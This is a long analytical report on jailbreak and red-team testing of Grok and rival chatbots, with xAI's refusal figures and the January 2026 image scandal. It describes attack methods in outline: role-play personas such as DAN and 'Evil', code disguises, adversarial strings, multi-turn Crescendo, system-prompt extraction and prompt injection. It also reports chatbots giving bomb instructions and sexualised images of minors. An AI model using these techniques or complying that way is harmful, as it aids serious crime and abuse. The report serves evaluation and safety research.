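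The first jailbreak was a role-play prompt, which the testers used to ask how to make a bomb. The second was a programming prompt that disguised a question about extracting an illegal drug as a task of translating text into code. The third used a machine-optimised string, and the combined prompt was one that Adversa AI had published the year before.

| Chatbot | Role-play | Programming | Machine-optimised string | Combined | Total out of 4 |
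|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Claude | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Bing | No | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| Gemini | No | Yes | No | Partial | 1.5 |
| ChatGPT | No | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| Le Chat | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |
| Grok | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 3 |

"Yes" means the testers judged the jailbreak successful. Grok and Le Chat did worst, both failing on the same three prompts, while Llama resisted all four.

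For the role-play attack, Adversa AI used a less popular relative of the most famous prompt, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), because developers had had more than a year to study DAN itself. The testers worried that a company might have added DAN to its training examples, or set a filter to recognise its wording, without fixing the weakness behind it.

For the machine-optimised string, they instead used the best-known example. It came from work by Zou and colleagues that was front-page news in July 2023, when Metz (2023) reported it for the New York Times. All seven chatbots blocked it. ChatGPT returned an error instead of a refusal, as if the prompt had never reached the model. Adversa AI inferred that OpenAI had blacklisted the published string in an external filter, and that ChatGPT could still be vulnerable to other strings of the same kind.

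An error message alone can't prove this, but it fits what Zico Kolter, one of the researchers behind the strings, had said about the companies' response. His team warned OpenAI, Google and Anthropic before publishing. According to Fast Company Middle East, the companies had time to stop the exact attacks in the paper but not "to block adversarial attacks more generally", and Kolter said his team had thousands more. At least for ChatGPT, the refusals therefore probably reflect the developer's response to a published attack. The string may not have transferred to some of the other chatbots, since Zou and colleagues' strings had hardly worked on Claude 2 even when they were new.

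The combined prompt was also old, but it worked at least partly on every chatbot except Llama. Adversa AI's digest *Towards Trusted AI Week 16* records that the company announced a universal jailbreak for several chatbots in April 2023. SoS-VO's *The Hacking of ChatGPT Is Just Getting Started*, a summary of a Wired article, lists GPT-4, Bing, Bard and Claude among the chatbots it worked on. The prompt in the 2024 test was probably the same one or a close relative. If so, four large developers had left a published jailbreak working for a year, and it also worked on two chatbots that launched after it appeared, which makes Grok's failure an ordinary case of transfer.

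### Why Grok's score is not like for like

During the role-play test, Adversa AI noticed that Grok gave information about making a bomb without any jailbreak. That question could not be used to test the jailbreak, so the testers chose one that Grok refused when asked directly, about the sexual abuse of children. Grok answered it in detail under the role-play prompt, after some further steps.

The testers wrote that the drug question was again not off limits for Grok with the programming prompt, so they moved to more objectionable questions and got the information they wanted after a few follow-up messages. Grok's two "Yes" results in these columns therefore come from different questions than the other chatbots' results.

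The finding on the extreme question is serious. Grok had a restriction on that subject, and an existing role-play prompt got past it, which is a jailbreak by any definition. A permissive refusal policy doesn't explain the result, because no reading of "spicy" could excuse an answer on that subject.

But the change of questions makes it difficult to compare Grok with other chatbots. Grok answered the bomb question without a jailbreak, while Claude and ChatGPT refused it even with the jailbreak. On the extreme question, only Grok's result is known. Given the same prompt, Le Chat might have refused, which would have made Grok the weaker of the two, or it might have answered. The harder question made Grok's test more demanding, and the follow-up messages made it easier to fail, but there's no way to tell which mattered more.

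The scoring also varied. With the programming prompt, Gemini gave some information that the testers thought they could expand with further questions, and they scored this as a full success because Gemini hadn't refused. With the combined prompt, Gemini again gave some information without much detail, but they scored it as partial. Gemini would score 1 out of 4, level with Claude and Bing, if both answers counted as partial, or 2, level with ChatGPT, if both counted as full successes.

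Because there was only one prompt of each kind, small decisions like these can change the ranking. Only the role-play prompt separated Grok and Le Chat from ChatGPT. Without it, all three chatbots would have two failures out of three. Grok had also answered the original question for that prompt without a jailbreak.

Even the widest gap in the table, between Grok and Llama, could be due to chance. Three of the eight attempts on these two chatbots succeeded, all on Grok. If the three successes had fallen at random among the eight attempts, all of them would have landed on the same chatbot one time in seven. This calculation treats the four prompts as independent trials, which is a generous assumption because the test used only one example of each family.

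Adversa AI warned that this was "not a comprehensive comparison". The company sells red teaming, which it advertises in the post, and it invented two of the four jailbreaks. It therefore had an interest in showing that chatbots fail and that its methods work, but no obvious reason to favor Le Chat over Grok. The post also contains careless errors, such as referring to six chatbots in one place and seven in others.

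Press coverage was less cautious. Adversa AI's digest *Towards Secure AI Week 14* relays a report in The Register and describes Grok's performance as the poorest in the group, although Adversa's own table has a tie. The digest mentions Grok's willingness to give explicit instructions for illegal acts, which may explain the difference. Grok answered a dangerous question directly and a worse one under a jailbreak, so someone choosing a chatbot for a teenager could reasonably rank it last. That ranking would reflect both what xAI chose to allow and how strong its safeguards are, while the table was supposed to measure only the strength of the safeguards.

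The distinction disappeared in a later summary. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an entry titled *Grok AI Chatbot Enables Harmful and Illegal Content via Jailbreaks and Misinformation* (2024). Its AI-generated summary names only Grok and attributes the chatbot's bomb-making instructions to common jailbreak techniques, although Grok had given information on bombs without a jailbreak. The entry does not mention that the same tests had jailbroken five other chatbots at least once.

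Le Chat, which tied with Grok at the bottom of the table, also came from a company that had presented its chatbot as relatively hands-off. Mistral AI wanted its models to be "as little opinionated as possible", and its moderation system would warn users about sensitive subjects "in a non-invasive way". 404 Media had reported on an earlier Mistral model released with far fewer guardrails than competitors used.

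This is suggestive, but it covers only two chatbots, and Mistral never promised to answer what others refuse. Weak safety training is a simpler explanation for Le Chat's result. Zhou and colleagues found that Mistral's small open-weight models complied with most harmful requests when given even a rough first draft of a jailbreak. Adversa AI also didn't describe asking Le Chat the questions directly, so Le Chat, too, may have answered some of them without a jailbreak.

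### Why a permissive promise might invite attack

A promise like xAI's could lead more people to attack a chatbot, or it could come with design choices that make each attack more likely to succeed. A chatbot could have either problem without the other.

Anyone can check Grok's promise by asking it a question that ChatGPT refuses and posting a screenshot, which is the simplest reason to expect more attacks. People did this at once. The malware request came within days of the wider release, and Musk himself had advertised Grok with a drug question. But these were direct questions, and they show that the promise attracted curiosity rather than jailbreaks.

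People also attack newly released chatbots that don't promise fewer refusals. Adversa AI says the first jailbreak of GPT-4 came two hours after its public release. In 2023 most jailbreak research targeted OpenAI's products, probably because so many people used them. Grok was open to a small group of testers and then to paying subscribers of X, Musk's social network. Popularity may attract far more jailbreak attempts than marketing does. Separating the two effects would require comparing jailbreak attempts per user on chatbots with different policies, which none of the tests from this period did.

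In Adversa AI's test, the testers asked Grok more questions than they had planned, and more extreme ones, because it had answered the ordinary ones. Any tester who wants to find a chatbot's limits will do the same, so a permissive chatbot tends to end up with the most shocking transcript in a comparison, even if a stricter one would have given the same answer to the same question. This evidence comes from one test, though it probably applies to others. The testers were reacting to Grok's answers, and would have done the same if xAI had promised nothing.

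Another possible reason is that attackers take the promise as a sign of weak filtering. They might assume that a company advertising fewer refusals has also put less work into enforcing the ones it kept. xAI's launch post supported that assumption, since it described safeguards as future work. But this account of attackers' reasoning is conjecture. Testing it would require interviews with them or a record of which products they try first.

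The promise of fewer refusals is also an unreliable guide for attackers. Grok refused the malware request and blocked the machine-optimised string. Musk later advertised Grok 3 as "based", slang for saying what one thinks regardless of others' opinions, but early testers found that it handled provocative prompts much like its rivals, according to Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025).

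### Grey areas near a line drawn further out

Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider (2025) that a company which doesn't draw a hard line at everything unpleasant will have "a more complex problem with more gray areas". She was talking about sexual content on Grok, which by then had explicit modes, and the difficulty of keeping illegal material out. Although she wasn't discussing jailbreaks, her argument extends to them fairly naturally.

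If a company forbids all sexual content, its classifier only has to recognise that a request is sexual, which is usually obvious from the words. If the company allows sexual content about adults, the classifier also has to work out how old the people in a story are, and a user can lie about that or leave it vague. Fallon McNulty of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American child protection organisation, made a similar point when she said that allowing explicit material is "much more nuanced" than having hard rules (quoted in Tangermann, *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*). Musk's browser-search standard has the same difficulty, because it depends on how detailed an answer is as well as its subject.

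Strict policies have grey areas too. A policy of refusing everything about explosives leaves it unclear whether a chatbot should help with a chemistry student's homework or answer a question about mining. Loosening the policy doesn't obviously create more borderline cases, but it changes which requests are borderline. When a strict chatbot answers a borderline request it should have refused, the request is often mild. A permissive chatbot is already allowed to answer mild requests, so the ones it answers by mistake are more likely to be severe.

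The risk is therefore greatest when a company replaces a simple rule about subjects with one that depends on facts the chatbot can't check. A company could avoid much of this risk by allowing whole subjects, such as crude humour, while keeping flat bans on others. Pfefferkorn's argument is a plausible account of how safeguards work, and McNulty's agreement adds some support because her organisation handles reports of abuse material, but neither offered a measurement. To test the argument properly, researchers would need to train or instruct the same model to follow a strict policy and a permissive one, then try the same jailbreaks under each on requests that both policies forbid.

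Pfefferkorn later told PBS that American law has no exception that allows developers to produce illegal imagery for research or testing, while malicious users will try every way around a safeguard. This constrains every developer of image generators. It is probably worse for one that permits explicit images, because its most important safeguard must separate legal explicit images from illegal ones, and it can't legally test that safeguard by trying to produce illegal images.

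### A persona set by the system prompt

*HumorReject* has a more specific explanation for Grok's poor result in Adversa AI's test. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models to deflect harmful requests with jokes, so they had to explain why Grok, which already joked, had done badly. They think Grok's joking refusals were easy to bypass because they came from instructions for humour in its system prompt, a copy of which had leaked, and not from training.

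Their own method trains the model to answer harmful requests with humour. They took 200 harmful requests and paired each with a harmless joke as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. They added 200 ordinary requests with a normal answer preferred and a joke rejected, so the model would learn to answer these normally. Then they trained two small open-weight models on the 400 examples.

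The method was meant to stop attacks that make a model begin its answer with agreement. Many models learn to refuse mainly through their first few words, so a model that has already started with "Sure" may carry on and comply. But a joke can follow "Sure" without becoming harmful. Across five such attacks, the average share of safe answers rose from 63.2% to 98.8% on a Llama 3 model and from 6.6% to 96.6% on a Mistral model. On the Llama model, the method worked less well against attacks that disguised the request, often as code. The average share of safe answers to those attacks rose from 41.0% to 84.0%, compared with 89.0% for an existing defence.

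This is decent evidence that a joking manner doesn't have to make a chatbot unsafe, but the evidence about Grok is much thinner because Wu and colleagues didn't test it. They gave other models a system prompt with instructions to refuse harmful requests humorously. Two small models followed it poorly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it better, but the researchers still considered them vulnerable because users could avoid the prompt.

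That objection applies to someone who runs a model with their own instructions. A person using Grok on X can't remove xAI's system prompt and has to override it through their own messages. Wu and colleagues also found that the humorous prompts could improve safety while they were in place. They therefore warn that a company might rely on such a prompt instead of proper refusal training.

Their explanation also doesn't fit Adversa AI's result on the bomb question. Grok answered it without any attempt to override its system prompt, which was presumably in place. Either xAI allowed the answer or Grok's refusal training didn't cover it. The persona could have contributed to the later failure on the extreme question, where the role-play prompt gave Grok a different character. To find out, a tester would need to run the same jailbreak on the same Grok model with and without the humorous instructions.

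There is better evidence that system prompts affect Grok's answers in general. In February 2025, xAI confirmed that an employee had added a line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company removed the line after users noticed (Fortune, 2025). Because the change came from inside xAI, it doesn't show that a user could have overridden Grok's instructions. Musk came closer to conceding that a few months later, when he said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated" (The Irish Times, 2025). But he was describing a later version, and eagerness to please is also a problem for chatbots with strict policies.

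### Users who already have their answer

There is also a good argument that a permissive policy should reduce attacks. People write jailbreaks to get answers that a chatbot refuses, so they have no reason to write one if it answers. Someone who wants a vulgar poem has to trick a strict chatbot but can just ask a permissive one.

Suppose a strict chatbot refuses 1,000 users, of whom 900 want crude jokes or explicit fiction and 100 want help with weapons. All 1,000 have a reason to jailbreak it. If a permissive chatbot allows the jokes and fiction, only the 100 still have a reason. A promise of fewer refusals would have to attract ten times as many people seeking help with weapons to bring the number of would-be attackers back to 1,000.

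But in this example, just as many people seek help with weapons as before. The permissive chatbot has fewer attackers, and all of them want something dangerous. A company that counted jailbreak attempts would see a 90% drop, while the risk that most people worry about stayed the same. That risk might even grow if the promise attracted a few more of these users.

The argument also leaves out people who attack a chatbot without wanting the answer. Adversa AI's testers had no use for bomb instructions, and when Grok supplied them, the testers looked for a question it would refuse. Researchers, security companies and hobbyists who enjoy the challenge will usually do the same, and they produce many of the jailbreaks that others later copy. Having fewer frustrated users also wouldn't protect Grok much from jailbreaks that people had already written for ChatGPT.

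Nobody has measured the effect directly in these cases. The closest evidence comes from xAI workers who spoke to Business Insider in 2025. Twelve current and former employees said they regularly came across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated material involving the abuse of children, and one was shocked by how many people were looking for it, according to Tangermann. Allowing explicit content about adults had clearly not ended the demand for illegal content. But the workers had no figures for other companies, and xAI filed no reports with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for 2024, so a comparison with competitors' reports would be meaningless. We can't tell from the workers' accounts whether Grok received more or fewer forbidden requests per user than its rivals.

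## Later Grok models and the Grok image generator

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025 and has updated Grok several times since. Security companies kept trying known jailbreaks on the new versions, and in August 2025 xAI began publishing its own figures on how often Grok refuses. Grok also gained an image generator with a setting for adult content. Regulators reacted far more strongly to the images than to any jailbreak, and most of the trouble came from requests that Grok simply answered.

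### Grok 3 and its leaked system prompt

Adversa AI reran its 2024 test within days of Grok 3's launch. *Grok 3 Jailbreak and AI Red Teaming* reports that the testers first tried a known role-play jailbreak, and it worked. Grok 3 answered questions about making a bomb, extracting the drug DMT and getting rid of a body. A programming prompt also worked, as did an adversarial prompt, a category that includes machine-optimised strings. Grok had blocked the adversarial string in the 2024 test, but Adversa AI doesn't specify whether it used the same one on Grok 3.

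Adversa AI concluded that every jailbreak approach had worked on Grok 3. Tangermann reported in *Researchers Find Elon Musk’s New Grok AI Is Extremely Vulnerable to Hacking* that three of four had worked, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had resisted all four. Adversa AI's post shows only three approaches, so the fourth may have failed and been left out. If so, Grok 3 got the same score as its predecessor.

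Its failure on the role-play prompt was fairly ordinary. Adversa AI's *AI Red Teaming Reasoning LLM US vs China* tested seven other models that reason before they answer, and a jailbreak of the same family got four of them to answer the bomb question.

Adversa AI doesn't mention asking Grok 3 these questions without a jailbreak, and Grok had answered the bomb question directly in 2024. xAI later acknowledged in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that earlier generations of Grok had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity". It gave no figure, but the admission makes it more likely that Grok 3 would have answered some of the questions anyway, which would mean the jailbreak had less effect than it appeared to.

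The testers also obtained Grok 3's full system prompt. Grok declined when they asked for it directly, so they used what they call advanced tricks. An attacker who knows the exact wording of a rule can write a request that avoids it. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief executive, told Futurism that such a leak gives attackers "the blueprint of how the model thinks". That is an exaggeration, because a system prompt contains neither the model's weights nor anything it learned in refusal training.

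xAI evidently came to think that it could live with this risk. By August 2025 it was publishing the system prompts for its consumer products, so that people could see what instructions Grok received. The published set was incomplete, at least in July. The Grok account blamed a run of offensive output that month on instructions that included not being afraid to offend people. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that these instructions were missing from the prompts xAI had published (Willison (2025) added this as an update to his post on Grok 4).

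### Grok 4 under two multi-turn methods

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. For the first weeks, outside tests were therefore the main public evidence about its safeguards.

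NeuralTrust, a company that sells defences against jailbreaks, jailbroke Grok 4 two days after its launch. *Grok-4 Jailbreak* (Pignati, 2025) describes how the company's researchers combined their Echo Chamber method with Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers had published in 2024. Both methods use a series of harmless-looking messages that build on the chatbot's own replies until it gives a forbidden answer. The combination succeeded in 67% of attempts to get instructions for a Molotov cocktail, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for a toxin.

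Pignati doesn't give the number of attempts. A rate of 67% could mean 2 successes in 3 or 20 in 30. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be 9% to 99% in the first case and about 47% to 83% in the second. The researchers worked by hand over two days, so they probably made few attempts. If so, the differences between the three subjects could easily be due to chance.

NeuralTrust reports no success rate for direct questions, so it is also unclear how much the attack added. Grok 4 flagged the conversation when the researchers' early messages were too direct, so they switched to milder ones. This suggests that Grok 4 had a real safeguard, but Pignati doesn't explain whether the success rates include the failed early attempts.

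SecurityWeek reported at the time that the final push typically worked within two rounds, and that otherwise Grok recognised the intent and refused. Pignati's page, last updated in October 2026, makes the stronger claim that the push worked within two turns whenever the earlier messages had made some progress. Both accounts are compatible with the attack often failing before that stage.

The test had no comparison model either. Pignati compares Grok 4's rates with a 10% rate for a hardened version of GPT-4o, but the method he describes covers only Grok 4. He also reports that Crescendo alone had succeeded 10 times out of 10 in Microsoft's tests on GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3 and Llama 2. Since Crescendo had already worked on chatbots with stricter policies, its success on Grok 4 is weak evidence that a permissive policy made Grok easier to break.

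NeuralTrust tested Grok 4 without a system prompt through xAI's API, which lets other companies build on the model. xAI later reported in its August model card that including the refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers, so NeuralTrust had tested Grok 4 without one of its main safeguards. The results are a reasonable guide to what a business gets if it connects to Grok and adds no instructions, but a poor guide to the consumer app.

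The security company SplxAI tested Grok 4 without a system prompt, with one written for a finance chatbot, and with a strengthened version of that prompt. Its tests included prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text a model processes. Pignati relays that without a system prompt, Grok 4 followed hostile instructions in more than 99% of these tests. It scored 0.3% for security, against 33% for GPT-4o. These results are better evidence than NeuralTrust's rates that Grok 4 was weak without a system prompt, because SplxAI compared it with a competitor.

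### The "spicy" setting and the images of January 2026

In July 2025 xAI released a new version of its image and video generator. It included a "spicy" mode that removed protections against adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. In its assessment of Grok, Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that xAI also offered companion characters that took part in explicit erotic role-play. Adults who used these features were using the product as designed.

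Some of Grok's later output was clearly not part of the design. From December 2025, people used Grok to make sexually suggestive images of young women and girls, which they shared on X. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had created and published images of minors in minimal clothing. Common Sense Media also found that companions built for teenagers could start producing explicit content during long use.

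xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned sexualising children and depicting people's likenesses "in a pornographic manner". It did not mention undressing real people or editing them into revealing clothes. A picture of a real adult in a bikini isn't obviously pornographic, so it was unclear whether xAI's policy forbade the edits that later caused so much of the outcry. The policy's ban on violating a person's privacy could have covered them, but it was much too vague to tell an image generator which edits to refuse.

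| Output | xAI's policy | What a user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit images of invented adults | Allowed | Choose the "spicy" setting |
| Real adults edited into bikinis | Unclear | Ask |
| Sexualised images of children | Forbidden | Ask |

The third row shows a failure of baseline compliance. xAI forbade the images, but news reports describe Grok producing them from users' prompts and do not mention a special technique. A tester who reported only the effect of a jailbreak would miss this failure.

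The events fit Pfefferkorn's argument about grey areas, since Grok had to judge whether the person in a photograph was real and how old she was. But Grok was also unusual because it both edited photographs and published the results on a social network. A stricter image generator with the same reach might also have had trouble with bikini pictures, which a ban on nudity would not cover.

Governments responded within days. India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on the action it had taken and called for a review of how Grok processed prompts and generated images, according to Tech Digest's *X warns users against prompting Grok to generate illegal content*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI two days later. X warned users and said it removed illegal content and suspended the accounts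 responsible.

xAI then changed the product. It limited image generation and editing in the second week of January. On 14 January it announced that it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing real people into "revealing clothing such as bikinis", for paying subscribers as well as everyone else. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) carried the statement. With the block, xAI had turned an unclear case into a request that Grok should refuse.

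At first, it was easy to get Grok to edit photographs of real people into sexualised poses despite the block, Peters wrote in The Verge's *X claims it has stopped Grok from undressing people*. Months later, researchers told WIRED that the filters seemed to have reduced the number of images that undressed real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Users on Reddit and deepfake forums complained about the tighter moderation, which is modest further evidence that it worked.

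WIRED also found explicit videos of women who appeared to be synthetic. Users often got graphic results by describing what they wanted without explicit words. This is a jailbreak if it gets a sexual image of a real woman past the filter. If the woman is an invented adult, the user may only have avoided a false positive, since xAI allows adult content.

### One prompt on ChatGPT and Grok

In May 2026 the security company Mindgard examined a viral prompt that made ChatGPT produce eerie images. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* reports that ChatGPT produced scenes of torture, mutilation and sexual abuse after its researchers changed a word or two. The prompt left the content open, without naming any of these subjects, and presented the usual restrictions as lifted. In June, Mindgard found that the same prompt worked on Grok, and it reports success on several other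 image generators.

The jailbreak transferred from ChatGPT's image generator, which has a reputation for caution, to Grok's, which is known for permissiveness, but ChatGPT produced the worse images. Grok's violent images resembled horror films and its nudes resembled magazine centrefolds, while ChatGPT's images looked like crime-scene photographs or illicit phone footage. Mindgard considered Grok's output unacceptable but "nowhere near as horrifying". These are the researchers' impressions of images they selected, without counts or independent ratings.

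Mindgard takes the difference as evidence of what each model tends to produce once its safeguards fail. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, suggested to Axios that each company's training material could be the cause. Neither company has disclosed enough to check this. An open-ended prompt is also a poor way to compare the strength of safeguards, because the two image generators in effect created and responded to different requests.

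Grok's policy also complicates the comparison. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* quotes a warning in xAI's terms of service that users should expect "sexual situations, or violence" if they choose certain features or use suggestive language. A studio nude of an invented woman is close to what the "spicy" setting is meant to produce, so the jailbreak may have done little more in that case than produce a permitted kind of image without the user choosing it. Grok's images of mutilated bodies are harder to explain as intended behaviour, though xAI's warning about violence leaves some doubt.

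When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually produce prohibited content, and it shared a video of the jailbreak working on the weekend before the article. Both accounts can be true if the prompt works only some of the time. If it works once in 20 tries, for example, a tester who makes ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing only refusals. Mindgard doesn't report how many attempts it needed, so the real rate could be much higher or lower than one in 20.

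Garraghan also predicted to Axios that the technique could be adapted to make deepfakes of real people, and that more testing would probably turn up worse images. If someone used the prompt to sexualise a real person's photograph, it would defeat the restriction xAI introduced in January, which would be a more serious failure than the nudes Mindgard found.

Mindgard reported the problem to xAI's safety address on 12 June and received an automated reply the same day. xAI, which had renamed itself SpaceXAI on 6 July according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), did not answer Axios's request for comment. Mindgard quotes no statement from OpenAI either, but OpenAI seems to have acted, because Mindgard had to vary the prompt slightly to get the images again when it retested ChatGPT. Mindgard inferred that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's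 underlying behaviour.

### xAI's own refusal figures

The Grok 4 model card, last updated on 20 August 2025, was xAI's first detailed account of that model's safeguards. To measure refusals, xAI wrote thousands of requests with clear criminal intent, sent them to Grok both on their own and inside jailbreaks, and used another model to judge whether Grok had refused. Similar tests appear in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026).

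| Model | Date of card | Harmful requests answered when asked directly | Harmful requests answered under jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0% | 0–1% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 5–7% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 0% | 0–2% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 1.1% | 0.73% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 0.93% | 0.04% |

The ranges cover different versions of a model and jailbreaks placed in either the user's message or the system prompt. The numbers are very low, and if they are accurate, the later models have little of the baseline compliance that made the first Grok hard to test.

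There are several reasons to be careful with these results, though. xAI wrote in the Grok 4 card that it had translated the requests into six languages. Three months later, it admitted that an error had limited its earlier tests to the English ones. When it included the other languages for Grok 4.1, the rate for direct requests was 5% to 7%. Part of the rise could come from the new model, but Grok 4's 0% applies only to English. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported the same 0%, also before the correction.

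xAI's reported rate of harmful answers for Grok 4.1 was 7% without jailbreaks and 2% with them, so jailbreaks appear to have made it safer. Grok may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused because of them. xAI had found with Grok 4 that a warning about jailbreaks in the system prompt greatly reduced their success. Another possibility is that the 2% includes only requests Grok would have refused without a jailbreak, since xAI describes the test as measuring whether jailbreaks make Grok answer requests "it previously would have refused". In that case, the 2% would come on top of the 7%, and the full rate under attack could be as high as 9%.

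The jailbreak tests for Grok 4.1 and 4.20 used single messages built from templates, whereas NeuralTrust had broken Grok 4 with conversations. Longer attacks can produce very different results. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* found that turning on reasoning cut the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast by 44.83 percentage points. xAI added multi-turn attacks to its tests for Grok 4.5. For Grok 4.6, it reported a separate 1.0% rate for long attacks, including Crescendo, one of the two methods in NeuralTrust's test.

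NeuralTrust's success rates of between 30% and 67% can't be compared directly with SpaceXAI's 1%. NeuralTrust's researchers adjusted their messages by hand and tested a model without a system prompt, while SpaceXAI tested Grok 4.6 with its production safeguards and included many other attacks. Running NeuralTrust's original conversations on both models under the same conditions would show whether its attack now succeeds less often.

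Even within one model card, results depend heavily on the test. Grok 4.20 answered 0% of requests when xAI put template jailbreaks in the system prompt. xAI also ran an automated audit, in which another program builds detailed scenarios to pressure the model into misbehaving. In that audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 14% of the chat scenarios and in 32% of those where the system prompt encouraged it. The 32% rate was up from 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1, an increase xAI attributed to Grok becoming better at following system prompts.

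That side effect is awkward because xAI had relied on the system prompt to make Grok 4 refuse. It later relied more on training. It trained Grok 4.1 on examples of suitable answers to harmful and harmless requests, and trained Grok 4.20 to reason about the refusal policy. Wu and colleagues had recommended roughly this approach when they blamed the first Grok's weakness on instructions for humour. But businesses that use the API can still write their own system prompts, and Grok 4.20 followed harmful ones more readily than Grok 4 had.

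Grok 4.20 also did worse on malicious tasks that require tools, such as carrying out a fraud in several steps. It complied with 30% of them without any jailbreak, compared with 14% for Grok 4. The near-perfect refusal rates in the table cover only conversation.

The 0.04% for Grok 4.6 comes from a set of jailbreaks, including published ones, that SpaceXAI continually updates. On StrongREJECT, a public test from the same project as the grading scheme described earlier, the rate rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9% for Grok 4.6, both still low. The results on the two tests may differ because SpaceXAI had patched the attacks in its own set.

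xAI also applies safety classifiers to users' requests. These input filters cover biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children. For Grok 4.1, the filters missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge and 20% when xAI added a prompt injection. For chemistry, the rate rose from 0% to 12%. A request that passes the filter still has to get past the model's refusal training, so these are not success rates for the whole system.

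None of these figures measures the image generator. Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 produce text, and Grok 4.20 passes image requests to a separate tool called Grok Imagine. For example, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 complied with 0% of harmful requests in its child-safety test, but that result doesn't show whether the January 2026 failure could happen again.

### Where xAI draws the line now

xAI still presents Grok as less restrictive than its competitors, but the claim has become narrower. In 2023 it promised answers to questions that other systems rejected. The model cards instead promise to avoid "over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". This is a promise of fewer needless refusals, which a strict developer could also make.

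In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI notes that two OpenAI models refused some of the tasks in a test of AI development work. It also reports that on its internal cybersecurity test, Grok 4.6 refused no harmless requests and complied with 6.9% of those that were harmful or dual-use (usable for either attack or defence). Three competing models from OpenAI and Anthropic complied with between 22.8% and 35.7% of the harmful or dual-use requests, so Grok is the strictest of the four by this measure. But SpaceXAI chose the requests and decided which ones a model should refuse, and a competitor may have allowed some of them on purpose.

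For most subjects, xAI now trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm or commit a crime. xAI concedes in the Grok 4 model card that a model often can't tell malice from curiosity, so a user who hides a bad purpose may get an answer without bypassing any safeguard. Role-play and fictional framing disguise the purpose of a request, which makes them well suited to getting around an intent-based rule.

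The company applies a firmer rule to the most dangerous subjects. Its filters for biological and chemical weapons look for particular topics, so a user can't get past them just by appearing innocent. This is close to the combination discussed earlier, in which a developer allows some subjects entirely and bans others outright. The 20% miss rate for Grok 4.1 shows that a topic ban still depends on how reliably the classifier detects the topic.

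xAI has changed its rules on images since January. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which took effect on 14 August under another new company name, SpaceXSI, forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and altering a real person's image to show them in a sexual context. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, had already recorded the clause in July. The policy has no general ban on sexual content about invented adults. It keeps the stated aim to "maximize your control" but drops a line from the 2025 version that let people use the service "as you see fit".

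The August policy also bans jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection by name. X had added a similar ban to its own terms in January, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. xAI's 2025 policy already barred users from circumventing safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team or had the company's "official blessing", and the new version requires written consent. Security companies that test Grok without that consent now risk losing their accounts.

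## DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and Hermes 4 as comparisons

When xAI launched Grok in 2023, it was a new company with an early beta, and it promised answers that other chatbots refuse to give. Old jailbreaks could have worked on Grok because the company and product were new, or because of that promise. Three launches in 2025 help to separate these explanations. The Chinese company DeepSeek was also a relative newcomer, but it advertised R1 for its reasoning and low cost and promised nothing about refusals. OpenAI was an established developer that had loosened its rules before it released GPT-5. Nous Research, which retrains other developers' open-weight models, presented Hermes 4's low refusal rate as an advantage.

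### Old jailbreaks on DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 with public weights in January 2025. By the end of the month, the security company KELA had jailbroken it with role-play prompts written for the first version of ChatGPT. KELA's *DeepSeek R1 Exposed* (2025) describes the "Evil Jailbreak", which tells the chatbot to play a character with no morals. The prompt worked on GPT-3.5 in early 2023, but according to KELA, its original wording no longer works on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Given this prompt, R1 wrote a program for stealing credit card details. "Leo", another persona prompt that had worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023, also worked on R1.

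This is a very direct test of whether old jailbreaks still work, but KELA shows single examples and doesn't count attempts or report asking R1 the same questions without the jailbreak. KELA mentions no jailbreak for some of its other examples. In one, R1 filled in a table of private details about OpenAI employees, which ChatGPT refused to do. The details appear to be invented, so this example shows both baseline compliance and inaccuracy.

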